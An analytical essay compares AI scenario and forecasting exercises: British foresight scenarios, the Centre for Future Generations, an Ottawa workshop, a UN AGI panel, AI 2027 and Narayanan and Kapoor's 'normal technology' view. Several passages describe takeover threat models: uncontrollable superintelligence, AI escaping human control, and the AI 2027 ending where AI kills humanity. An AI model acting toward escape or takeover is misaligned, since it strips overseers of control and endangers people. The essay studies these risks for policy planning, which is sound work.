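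As on the OECD's continuing path, the dates depend on which trend in time horizons holds. The office cites METR's finding that the horizon for software tasks rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or a doubling about every three months. An annex to the same report gives a doubling time of about seven months. From 12 hours, the horizon would need a little under four more doublings to reach a month of working time (about 167 hours). It would get there in early 2027 at the faster rate and in spring 2028 at the slower one.

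Both dates fall before 2029, when AI takes on month-long projects in the Transformation Economy scenario. The comparison is rough, because AI in the scenario makes few errors and handles far more than software, while METR's measure is based on a 50% success rate. The office calls the measure a useful signal for structured work such as programming, and says its own trajectories are not simply extrapolated from any one benchmark. It does not explain how it weighed the other evidence, so readers cannot work out how much faster progress would have to be to count as a take-off.

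The office also advises policymakers not to "over-fixate" on the AGI threshold, because AGI has no agreed definition and AI could transform society before reaching that threshold. In the office's own report, the number of scenarios that contain AGI depends on the definition used. The glossary defines AGI as human-level performance at most cognitive tasks, which AI achieves by 2030 in three of the five scenarios. The annex uses a stricter definition from the research literature, under which AGI can perform any cognitive task that a person can. Only the systems in Take-Off come close to that.

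This advice suits departments whose problems begin well before AI reaches the AGI threshold, such as those dealing with fraud or clerical jobs. It is less helpful for a government worried about AI that improves itself, because that danger depends on AI crossing a particular threshold, even if "AGI" is a poor name for it. Automated AI research separates Take-Off from the other four scenarios, so officials who stop watching for AGI still need to watch for automated AI research.

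### What the design leaves out

The scenarios are meant to exclude new policy by the British government. This makes them useful for stress tests, since a department can't judge what a law would achieve without knowing what would happen otherwise. But it also makes each scenario less believable as a whole. In 2023 the office conceded that it was implausible that the government would do nothing until 2030.

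The Augmented Growth scenario doesn't fully follow the rule. Its high score for cooperation depends on safety standards agreed by the EU and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five countries that includes Britain, and Britain could hardly join such an agreement without making policy. Because the scenario already includes an international agreement, a team would have difficulty using it to test the value of one.

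The same rule affected the tone of the first set of scenarios. The Government Office for Science left out any largely favourable future in 2023, because most of its experts believed that a good outcome would require government action. It then commissioned workshops in which 32 members of the public discussed the scenarios. Participants found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities, and the office acknowledged that the design of the scenarios had probably contributed. Participants had also voiced more concern than excitement before they saw the scenarios, so the design was not the only cause.

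The Government Office for Science also generally assumes in its 2026 scenarios that more capable AI will be more widely used, because greater reliability builds trust and creates more uses. Every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4. The office admits that laws, costs or habits could keep adoption low even if AI were very capable, and that fewer people would then lose their jobs. Its first set of scenarios included such a future, but none of the five new scenarios does.

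This is a serious gap because the office's own evidence suggests that the use of AI can lag far behind its abilities. In 2026 only about one in four British firms used AI, and within those firms fewer than a third of employees did. In one study the office cites, 90 per cent of people preferred advice they believed came from a human expert, even when the AI's advice was rated as better. Someone could therefore reasonably expect AGI by 2028 but little disruption to jobs by 2030, and they would have no scenario for testing a policy against that future.

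High adoption also depends on four conditions that appear only in an annex. Firms must have strong reasons to use AI, staff must change how they work, Britain must keep its access to foreign models, and neither regulation nor a public backlash may hinder adoption. The office gives no probabilities for these conditions, and they are probably linked. But if each independently had an 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be about 41 per cent. Each added condition makes a scenario less likely, even though the extra detail can make it more convincing.

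Although the office gives no probabilities, it says in its key findings what it considers likely. It writes that by 2030 AI systems "will likely operate even more autonomously" than in 2026. It also expects a few large companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI and international competition to continue. These findings are hard to read as anything but predictions, although the office asks readers not to treat them that way.

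They also affect how likely a reader should consider each scenario. In Open Frontier, many companies and countries compete to build the most advanced systems. If the office expects the market to stay concentrated, it must consider that part of Open Frontier less likely than the alternative. A department choosing which scenarios to study first would want to know this, but would have to work it out by comparing the findings with the scores. Nobody could later check whether the office was right, because "likely" might mean 55 per cent to one reader and 90 per cent to another.

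### How the health department chose three of the five

The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for its own planning, and the office presents this adaptation as a model for other departments. Health officials kept the critical uncertainties but assumed that AI would be highly capable. They reasoned that the strategic question was now how Britain would deploy, govern and profit from advanced AI, not whether it would exist.

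They then translated the remaining uncertainties into questions about health and care. Global cooperation, for instance, became a question of whether Britain builds or buys its AI, and how much it influences international standards. Adoption became partly a question of whether using AI would strengthen the country's own abilities or tie the health service to one supplier.

With capability fixed, the department kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future to make it a harsher test. It examined what each would mean for patients, staff, fairness, and the health and care systems. It also interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector about whether the scenarios were credible and complete, and revised them in response.

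The department thus supplied the judgement that the office had withheld. In all three of its scenarios, AI matches or exceeds the average person on most cognitive tasks by 2030, which meets the definition of AGI in the office's glossary. Some researchers think AI is unlikely to reach that level for decades. The department may have believed that high capability was very likely, or it may have wanted the hardest tests for its plans. Its stated reasons support both explanations, and the two motives justify different uses of the results. A scenario chosen as a hard test can show where a plan would fail, but it can't justify a decision about how many nurses to train.

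The department also lost some tests that matter to hospitals when it dropped the two slower scenarios. In Slow Burn, public opposition deters some uses of AI in health care, so a hospital might never make the savings it had counted on. In Open Frontier, hostile states and criminals frequently attack critical infrastructure even though AI has progressed slowly. A health service that had cut staff in expectation of reliable AI, or spent too little on computer security, could be in trouble in either scenario.

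The department's choice is still defensible, because three scenarios are easier to study closely than five and a planning team has to limit how many it considers. But if the department had given an explicit estimate, even a rough one such as "we think a slowdown has a one-in-five chance", other officials could have challenged the choice and revised it as evidence came in.

### The same method at the Centre for Future Generations

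The Centre for Future Generations also used morphological analysis for its five scenarios of July 2025. It began with 25 factors and kept nine that it judged fairly independent of one another. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, which gave 512 (2⁹) combinations.

Unlike the British office, the centre gave examples of the combinations it discarded and explained why. One of its nine questions is whether a single developer leads all its competitors by at least a year. Another is whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. If an American company leads, the two answers cannot both be yes. The centre discarded this pair of answers only where no international agreement on AI exists, presumably because under an agreement the leader could be a joint project of several countries. This rule fixes three of the nine answers and leaves six open, so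 it removes 2⁶, or 64, combinations.

Other deletions depended on opinion. The centre ruled out an AI arms race between the United States and China unless AI could make AI research at least three times faster, because it thought governments would otherwise be unlikely to treat AI as a top security priority. This judgement removed 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. Yet one of the British scenarios, Open Frontier, is close to what the centre ruled out. In it, progress has slowed and AI has not fully automated AI research, but the world has split into American and Chinese blocs and states wage cyberwar on each other.

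The centre kept another combination that British experts had considered less natural, since they associated high capability with low cooperation. In the centre's Diplomacy scenario, AI advances rapidly until a widely publicised incident frightens governments into working together. Two teams using the same method can therefore disagree about which futures are coherent, and they cannot use the method to settle the disagreement. The British scenarios appeared while the centre's own work was under way, and the centre still took them as support for its choice of method.

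*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios, each with two endings. They are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. The centre left out some futures because they seemed less useful to policymakers. It omitted, for example, a world in which powerful AI is free to download and nobody misuses it on a large scale, and stated that low probability was not the reason. It also chose the five partly to be "thought-provoking", which is a sensible aim for a workshop but makes a scenario's inclusion poor evidence of its probability.

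The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods but chose instead to draw attention to the decisions that could lead to each future. Its 20 outside advisers, none with direct ties to industry, included Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Hobbs, who worked on the Canadian and OECD exercises that also gave no odds. But the centre defined its nine questions precisely enough for others to add odds. A forecaster could estimate the chance that one developer will be a year ahead of its rivals by 2030, and anyone could check the answer afterwards. That would be much harder with the British scale, where the top score for capability requires a "substantial advantage" over experts in some fields.

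## The case for preparing first for early and dangerous arrival

A set of scenarios without odds can make delay look prudent. Officials who test policies against five futures will naturally favour measures that help in most of them, such as training staff or tightening computer security. A treaty with inspectors could matter far more if AI advances very fast, but it would do little if progress stalled, so officials tend to put it off until the outlook is clearer. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, who also gave no odds for their scenarios, want governments to start with the futures for which they are least prepared. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) offers Washington a milder version of this advice, which is that security leaders should be ready to adapt their plans to events that could occur this decade, whatever they expect of AI.

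### The argument from lead times

The argument has three premises: institutions take years to build, preparing too late does far more harm than preparing too early, and governments may be unable to reverse the worst of that harm.

The warning time runs from the first evidence that would convince most governments to the arrival of a dangerous system. If governments can build an institution within that time, they can safely wait for the evidence before starting. If building it takes longer, they must start earlier by the difference. For example, if an inspection agency takes five years to set up and the warning time is two years, work must start three years before most governments are convinced.

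The arrival date still determines how late a government can safely start work on the agency. If dangerous AI arrives in 2049, the work can wait until 2044. But if the government cannot rule out arrival within the next five years, it does not know whether it can wait at all.

The United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which member states agreed to create in 2024, is an example of L. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, the General Assembly approved the panel's terms in August 2025. The preliminary findings followed eleven months later, and the first full report is due in 2027. In those eleven months, METR's time horizon for software tasks would have tripled at the seven-month doubling rate and grown nearly sevenfold at the four-month rate. The panel only reviews evidence, so a body with powers of inspection would presumably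 take longer.

W is much harder to estimate. Developers release new models every few months and outsiders test them, which should give governments some notice. Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect little warning at the most dangerous stage, because a developer with one human-level system could run many copies of it on AI research. Britain's Take-Off scenario also assumes that AI repeatedly improves itself.

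The premise that preparing too late does more harm than preparing too early seems plausible for measures that take few resources. A government that drafts an emergency plan too early has wasted some staff time, while one that drafts it too late may face an attack or an uncontrollable system without a plan. The comparison is less clear for a measure that would keep useful AI out of hospitals for a decade.

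Irreversibility matters because governments usually learn from failure. After a plane crash, for example, investigators study what went wrong and regulators change the rules. If an AI system permanently escaped human control, nobody could apply the lesson.

The argument depends most on the lead-time premise. The other two premises explain why governments should care about dangerous AI, but if there were going to be ample warning, governments could wait for it before preparing. The lead-time premise is weakened by the fact that governments sometimes move fast. Cass-Beggs and da Mota themselves cite the 2008 financial crisis, the COVID-19 pandemic and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as shocks that suddenly made new policies acceptable. But in all three cases governments acted after the harm had begun and were still able to respond. Waiting until the first disaster is tolerable only if governments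 can still act afterwards, so the argument also depends on irreversibility.

### The Ottawa workshop of March 2025

The Centre for International Governance Innovation and Canada's Privy Council Office held a workshop on 26 March 2025 under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Participants received a background paper that set out 30 combinations of three uncertainties: how capable AI would be by 2030 (five levels), whether people could reliably control it (two outcomes), and how many developers would share the lead (many, a few or one).

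In sampling the 30 scenarios, Cass-Beggs and da Mota favoured fast progress because it is harder to handle and officials usually neglect it. They treated a plateau and continued fast progress as nearly interchangeable, since nobody could be sure during a plateau that it would last. They also focused on superintelligence rather than AGI because they thought AGI would be a brief stage.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main danger | Suggested response |
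|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Slightly better than in 2026, more reliable and widely used | Criminals and terrorists misuse it | Encourage adoption, strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice | Below AGI, but perhaps one breakthrough away | Accidents, and people gradually lose their role in decisions | Agree limits on AI in critical systems |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more superintelligences that people can control | War between their owners | Cooperate to prevent escalation |
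| Hyperpower | One superintelligence that people can control | Permanent tyranny | Build checks on whoever controls it |
| Rogue ASI | One or more superintelligences that nobody can control | Human extinction | Prevent its development anywhere |

Three of the five scenarios contain superintelligence because of this selection, so the count does not show how likely superintelligence is. A government that relied on the Ottawa set alone would also have no scenario between AI that falls short of human ability and AI that vastly exceeds it. Yet AI might stay at human level for years, for instance because computing power is scarce, and two of the British scenarios of 2026 describe roughly such a world.

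Cass-Beggs and da Mota relied on other people's forecasts for timing, including statements by some developers that they were on track to reach AGI by 2027. They warn that companies may exaggerate their progress, but add that similar dates were plausible according to whistleblowers, prediction markets and independent experts.

They also thought it highly unlikely that people could control a superintelligence, at least if it came soon, though their overview of the scenarios omits this judgement. They included Hypercompetition and Hyperpower because some companies and policymakers hope for such control. So they must consider Rogue ASI more likely than the other two if superintelligence arrives by 2030.

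They argue that even a five per cent chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible for governments to have no plan. The figure is an illustration, not their estimate. The same reasoning would apply at one per cent or 0.1 per cent, and they set no level below which a government could reasonably ignore the risk. A treasury therefore cannot use the argument alone to decide how much to spend on AI and how much on pandemics or earthquakes.

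### What the participants concluded

The participants discussed seven versions of the scenarios because the organisers split Hypercompetition by whether companies or states were in charge and Hyperpower by whether the United States or China was in charge.

In the group on American control, several participants named nuclear war as the main risk, since a rival might strike before the gap in power grew too wide. Participants also argued that belief in a superintelligence could cause the conflict even if none existed. If so, governments may need crisis plans before the arrival date in any technical forecast.

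The group on Chinese control identified no benefits, and some members thought such control would mean the end of the world. They regarded the United States as an ally with similar values. When asked what would happen if American politics changed, some suggested hoping to be on the United States' good side. These reactions probably reflect how Canadian security circles saw the two countries in early 2025 more than they reflect anything about AI.

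Participants in the Rogue ASI group expected events to move much faster than officials could make decisions. Their first priority was prevention through international agreements, followed by research on control and plans for surviving a disaster. Some considered destroying electronics worldwide with electromagnetic pulses, but acknowledged that this would cause mass starvation. The group also discussed trying to negotiate with the system. The discussion illustrates the irreversibility premise, because the most drastic remedies they considered for a system already at large would also have been catastrophic.

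Even the AI Stall group expected the spread of existing AI to transform national security. That weakens the case for focusing only on the fastest scenarios, though Cass-Beggs and da Mota do not argue for doing so.

They mainly recommend that governments prepare now for the full range of scenarios, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. They divide the measures into two kinds. "No regrets" measures would help in most scenarios, and include stronger cyber defences, support for displaced workers, protection for whistleblowers and international reporting of AI incidents. "Necessary bets", such as emergency shutdown plans or an agreement that could enforce a halt to superintelligence, would help mainly in one scenario.

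Cass-Beggs and da Mota say governments may need to implement both the "no regrets" measures and the bets as soon as possible. They consider it too slow to carry out the "no regrets" measures and only have the bets ready, as a cautious government would. They also want governments to prevent anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until the risk has been judged tolerable through a legitimate process. Countries without leading developers could lay the groundwork for agreements that the United States and China might join later.

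In a Canadian policy paper, RAS-NSA (2026) says the workshop concluded that governments must prepare now for human-level or superhuman systems within five years. This reports the workshop's priority accurately but omits the scenarios of stalled and slower progress that it also examined.

### The report to the UN's Council of Presidents

A panel on AGI gave similar advice. The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, made up of the Assembly's former presidents, called for the panel at its 2024 meeting in Seoul. Jerome Glenn, who heads a foresight network called the Millennium Project, chaired the panel, and its nine members included the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. According to the Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025), the panel formally submitted its report to the Assembly's president.

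The panel assumed that AGI, which it defined much as the British government does, might well arrive within this decade. In the Dutch edition, UNCPGA's *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)* (2025), the experts acknowledge disagreement about the date but say they all hold this view. They offer no probability or model of their own, but cite as evidence METR's study of time horizons, the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, the hundreds of billions of dollars companies were investing, and the growing use of AI in AI research.

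In *Future of AGI*, a June presentation, Glenn (2025) listed four reasons to prepare for early arrival: many experts used scaling laws to predict AGI before 2030, investment was about ten times that of the Manhattan Project, the leading laboratories had made AGI their main goal, and expert estimates had fallen from decades to single-digit years. These reasons show that an early date is possible, but not that it is likely. Heavy investment shows that companies expect to succeed, but companies have also expected success from technologies that failed. METR's trend is better evidence, but it mainly concerns software tasks at a 50% success rate.

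The date also came partly from the council. In its instructions, it told the panel that many experts believed AGI could come within one to five years, and asked the panel to stress the urgency of the matter. *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025) reprints these instructions. The nine experts may well have reached the same view unprompted, but their unanimity is weaker evidence than it would be if the council had left the question open.

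Their case for acting rests explicitly on lead times: AGI could emerge before the end of the decade, and national and international governance would take years to establish. They recommended a special session of the General Assembly to consider four steps:

- an observatory to track progress towards AGI and warn governments early
- an international system for certifying that AGI is safe
- a framework convention, meaning a treaty that sets common aims and leaves details for later
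- a study of whether the UN should have an agency for AGI

For the convention, the panel cites a 2024 proposal by Cass-Beggs and three colleagues, so the Canadian and UN advice partly shares an origin.

A year later the special session was still only a proposal. Glenn (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, listed it among points for discussion in a review for the council that May. He also relayed a complaint from Bengio, by then co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, that the panel had no working group on AGI. In this account, most of the panel's members worried more about current harms, inequality and the concentration of power, and some resisted discussing loss of control. The slow response supports the claim that institutions take years to build, and shows that an urgent report does not necessarily speed up the process.

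In 2025 Glenn forecast in his slides that AGI could arrive by mid-2030. In 2026 he divided AGI into stages. Some people thought the early stage had already arrived, while a middle stage, in which AI rewrites its own code to improve itself, could come between 2028 and 2031. Depending on which stage counts as AGI, the 2025 forecast either came true early, in those people's view, or moved later by about a year.

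### *AI 2027*

The best-known scenario with dates, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), came from outside government. The AI Futures Project published it on 3 April 2025, aiming to be as concrete and quantitative as possible, with predictive accuracy as the goal. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI and had earlier written a forecast called "What 2026 Looks Like". *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, says this forecast reads like a garbled but basically reasonable history of the following years. That praise is not independent, because Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo.

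The team wrote the story one period at a time, each following from the last, then scrapped it and started again. They drew on trend extrapolations, war games and comments from experts. In the story, AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027, and each generation of systems builds a more capable one until superintelligence arrives. Developers slow down in one ending, while in the other they race on and AI kills everyone by the mid-2030s to make room for solar panels and data centres.

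The title "AI 2027" misled many readers. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI, but that their median dates were later. For example, a forecaster might give 2027 a 20 per cent chance, 2028 15 per cent, 2029 12 per cent and 2030 10 per cent, and spread the rest over later years. The most likely year would be 2027, but there would be an 80 per cent chance of a later date, and the median would fall in 2030.

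### How the timeline model works

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new model of its timelines. Its central milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The forecasters proceed roughly as follows:

1. They choose a time horizon on METR's scale that would correspond to an Automated Coder.
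2. They use the past relationship between time horizons and "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, to estimate how much effective compute such a system would need.
3. They project when a leading developer will have that much, allowing for the growth of computing power and research staff and for the help that AI gives to AI research.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree strongly about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially as effective compute rises, and the answer can change the forecast enormously.

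The OECD's fast path shows how much such an assumption can matter. On that path, the length of tasks AI can handle doubles 20 times in about 61 months, with each doubling faster than the last. If today's AI could handle only tasks 64 times shorter than the path assumes, it would need six more doublings, but these would add just four months. At a constant seven months per doubling, they would add 42 months. When doublings accelerate, the date depends heavily on the assumed acceleration and hardly at all on how capable AI is now.

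By August 2026 Lifland and colleagues preferred another measure, the speed-up that AI gives software engineers at the leading companies. A speed-up of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they subtract 1 and estimate how quickly the remainder doubles. If AI made engineers 1.5 times as fast, the remainder would be 0.5. Three doublings would raise it to 4, which would make engineers five times as fast as they are without AI. They extend this trend to the speed-up expected from an Automated Coder. Speed-up is closer to what they want to predict, but they still have to decide how large it must become and whether its growth will stay steady. They also added a method based on revenue.

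### The critics and the revisions

Many critics attacked the story more than the model. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of a *Guardian* article from January 2026, reports that Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, called the scenario a work of fiction. Malcolm Murray, an author of the *International AI Safety Report*, argued more specifically that AI's abilities were too uneven for the scenario and that real-world inertia would delay any complete change in society.

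Murray's point about inertia applies more to jobs and public services than to AI research, which happens in a few companies that are eager to automate it. His point about uneven abilities is a stronger challenge to the timeline, because people still have to do any essential part of research that a system fails at.

The team replied mainly by comparing its story with events. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on its numerical measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the change from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July, a preliminary update raised the figure to about 75%. Counting from April 2025, the same arithmetic gives a period from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo warn that computing power and research staff will probably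 grow more slowly, which would delay these dates unless AI's own contribution to research compensated.

Their forecasts moved in both directions. Their December 2025 model gave much later dates than the original story. The Japanese technology editor 一色 attributes this change to physical limits that the earlier model had neglected, such as shortages of electricity and chips and the time needed to build data centres (*AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*). AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median earlier by more than a year.

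| Date of forecast | Whose date | Automated coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The *AI 2027* story | 2027 | 2027 |
| December 2025 | The new model, as 一色 reports it | May 2031 | July 2034 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo's own median | Late 2029 | |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's own median | Mid-2028 | |
| August 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Slightly earlier than before | |

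These shifts matter to a government with a five-year project. An inspection agency begun in April 2025 would be ready in April 2030, about a year before the model's date of May 2031 but nearly two years after Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028. A government that changed its plans with every update would never finish the agency. It would do better to choose measures by how long they take, and to include some it could finish before the earliest forecast dates.

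### If the early date passes

The main objection to this approach is that a government that prepares for one early date will have wasted money if the date passes, and people will be slower to believe its next warning. The reaction to *AI 2027* shows how this can happen. In January 2026 the Croatian magazine Bug ran a headline about Daniel Kokotajlo, *Predviđao je da će AI uništiti čovječanstvo do 2027* ("He predicted that AI would destroy humanity by 2027"), and added that he had now changed his mind. In fact, 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI, and the scenario placed human extinction years later, in one of its two endings. A ministry that had used the scenario to justify its budget would have struggled to explain the difference.

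Supporters reply that their case requires only that early arrival be possible. An estimate of a five per cent chance of AGI within five years implies a 95 per cent chance that it won't arrive in that time, so five years without AGI would hardly discredit the estimate. But an official could repeat the same estimate every five years without ever being proved wrong. To keep the public's trust, the official would have to explain what evidence would lower the estimate, and lower it when that evidence came.

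Supporters can also choose measures that would be useful even if dangerous AI did not arrive early. A participant in Ottawa compared preparation for superintelligence to wheelchair ramps, which also help people with prams and deliveries. RAS-NSA lists four risks from advanced AI and argues that all except loss of control could occur before AI surpasses human intelligence. Stronger cyber defences and better detection of new pathogens would therefore keep much of their value even if AGI never came.

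This reply is weaker for the "necessary bets". Stockpiles, citizen defence brigades and limits on the use of AI could cost a great deal if progress stalled, and a halt to AGI could delay new medicines. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call the costs of acting now "relatively modest" compared with the stakes, but they give no figures, and the description is unlikely to fit every measure on their list.

Some participants in Ottawa suggested limiting the waste by agreeing on measurable milestones and deciding in advance what governments would do when AI reached them. For example, governments could negotiate a halt now but apply it only if AI began doing most AI research by itself. The years of negotiation would then be over before the halt was needed, and most of the economic cost would be postponed. But the milestone would have to come early enough to leave time for enforcement, and developers would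 have to let outsiders see how much of their research AI was doing.

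## The case for planning around AI's effects instead of its arrival date

A policy that takes effect when AI reaches a milestone works only if officials can tell that AI has reached it, and if reaching it has important consequences. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) meets neither condition. In their view, the benefits and harms of AI depend mostly on who uses it, for what and under which laws, so governments should plan around those questions instead of an arrival date.

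### Why AGI makes a poor milestone

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The first explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the bomb soon changed world politics. They expect experts to disagree about whether a company has built AGI, and little to happen when the company announces that it has.

When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, while others saw a marginal improvement at best. The model could search the web and use software tools as it reasoned. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a more competent version would be superhuman at chess because it could download a chess program, even though language models themselves play badly. Such a system might meet some definitions of AGI and still fail at many ordinary jobs.

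The writer Jasmine Sun has collected more than 20 definitions. In *agi (disambiguation)*, she traces the term to Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, who popularised it in 2002. Goertzel meant systems with some self-understanding and control over themselves, which could learn to solve problems that nobody had foreseen when building them. Narayanan and Kapoor sort the definitions into three groups and find a flaw in each:

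- **Effects on the world.** In 2018 OpenAI defined AGI as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". No laboratory can test for this, because it depends on what firms and regulators let AI do. If the law forbids AI to run medical trials on people, it cannot replace a medical researcher, however capable it is.
- **Inner workings.** Some researchers ask whether a system truly understands cause and effect. They have no reliable way to observe this, and AI could transform the economy without it.
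- **Test results.** Forecasters on the platform Metaculus gave a 95 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by exam answers in mathematics, physics and computer science.

These flaws would cause trouble for anyone who wrote AGI into a law or treaty, especially because developers have commercial reasons to announce it early. But some threshold could still matter even if the term "AGI" is vague. The British government's foresight office also warns against fixating on AGI, yet treats automated AI research as a turning point. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and deny that any level of capability will bring sudden effects.

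### From invention to everyday use

They give their reasons in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. "Normal" does not mean minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They mean that AI will change society through the same slow stages:

- **Invention:** researchers develop new methods, such as large language models.
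- **Innovation:** companies turn the methods into products that people can use.
- **Adoption and diffusion:** individuals and firms take up the products, and use spreads as organisations, habits and laws change.

In slides that the World Bank hosts, Narayanan gives an example from programming. Language models are the invention, a code editor with built-in AI is the product, and the early adopters are individuals who build simple apps with it. In the last stage, people adapt to the technology, here through extreme personalisation.

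Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each stage has its own speed limit. Safety is one of these limits. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had information that would not exist when a hospital needed the prediction. Safety also slowed self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop. The game-playing system AlphaZero, which could lose millions of games without hurting anyone, taught itself chess in hours.

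Organisations need time to change. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came when owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

The essay's figures on the use of AI show why better models alone may not raise output much. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. This raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made those hours about 25 per cent more productive. If a far better model had doubled what people produced in those hours, the gain would have been only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent. A larger gain would require people to use AI for much more of their work.

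Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. They call this their median outcome but attach no probabilities to it. "Decades" is also a timeline, so their approach replaces a disputed date for AGI with a disputed date for AI's effects. The second date is more practical, because a labour ministry can survey firms every year to see how fast their use of AI is growing.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor answer fears about losing control of AI by separating capability from power. Capability is what a system can do, and power is its ability to change the world around it, which depends on the access people give it. They expect most firms to keep control because mistakes cost money. For example, the cautious self-driving car company Waymo prospered, while its more aggressive competitor Cruise lost its licence and closed. Where carelessness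 does not hurt a firm's business, they want regulators to penalise it.

This view leads to different policies from those Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, and they think drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They also see little value in American export controls on AI chips, since a lead of a few months hardly matters if diffusion takes decades. They do not oppose regulation in general. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, notes that their argument does not extend to laws against present harms, such as deepfakes and the displacement of workers.

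Their analysis leaves out military AI, which they say needs separate treatment. Unlike a transport or education ministry, a defence ministry cannot ignore this gap.

### Replies and revisions

Within weeks, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in *AGI is not a milestone* that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI. If it happened, some effects might be sudden even if most of the economy changed slowly, so they called for early warning systems. They still think AGI is the wrong thing to watch for, because AI could reach AGI long before or long after it could improve itself.

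Public interest in the essay *AI as Normal Technology* surged after GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) called this strange, because the essay's argument had never depended on models being weak. This protects the argument from changes of mood after each release, but also makes it harder to refute, because even a much more capable model would not count against it until people had had years to use the model.

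They did offer some earlier tests, predicting that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critical post on the forum LessWrong, argues that both predictions are failing. The evidence on forecasting gives that argument some support but does not yet refute the prediction, since AI systems had only drawn level with a professional team in Metaculus's comparison for the summer of 2026.

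The two men made a larger revision in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), a joint essay with members of the *AI 2027* team. Both sides agreed that AI would be mostly a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, if it ever did. They expected AI to reach top scores on existing benchmarks by 2028 but to keep failing at some routine tasks. They also expected it to remain unsuitable until at least 2029 for work that demands very high reliability.

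The agreement gives officials in both camps a shared basis for planning the next few years, but it also makes the arrival date matter again. If AI is normal only until strong AGI arrives, a government needs some idea of when that might be before deciding how long to rely on ordinary institutions.

### Canada's two reports

Policy Horizons Canada has published two reports that examine the effects of AI without predicting when AGI will arrive. The 2025 report, subtitled *Policy considerations*, sets out ten insights and, for each, describes the present situation, possible futures and what those futures would mean for policy.

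Half of the insights concern everyday life. Household products could come with AI and sensors as standard, firms could collect far more data about adults and children, and AI could manage friendships and romances. The internet could lose its main source of income if AI agents visited websites for people and nobody saw the advertisements. Three more concern limits on what AI can do or where people will accept it. Bias may be permanent because people disagree about what is fair, predictions of individual behaviour may never be good enough to justify their use, and mistrust could hold back adoption. The other two concern security. Small groups could gain abilities that only states used to have, and AI that runs on a phone would be hard to regulate.

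A Dutch case in the report supports the emphasis on institutions. The tax authority used a self-learning system to predict fraud in childcare benefits, and it wrongly identified tens of thousands of families as owing large debts. Some families lost their homes, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Although the system was far less capable than AGI, it did such damage because the tax authority had the power to demand repayment and acted on its results.

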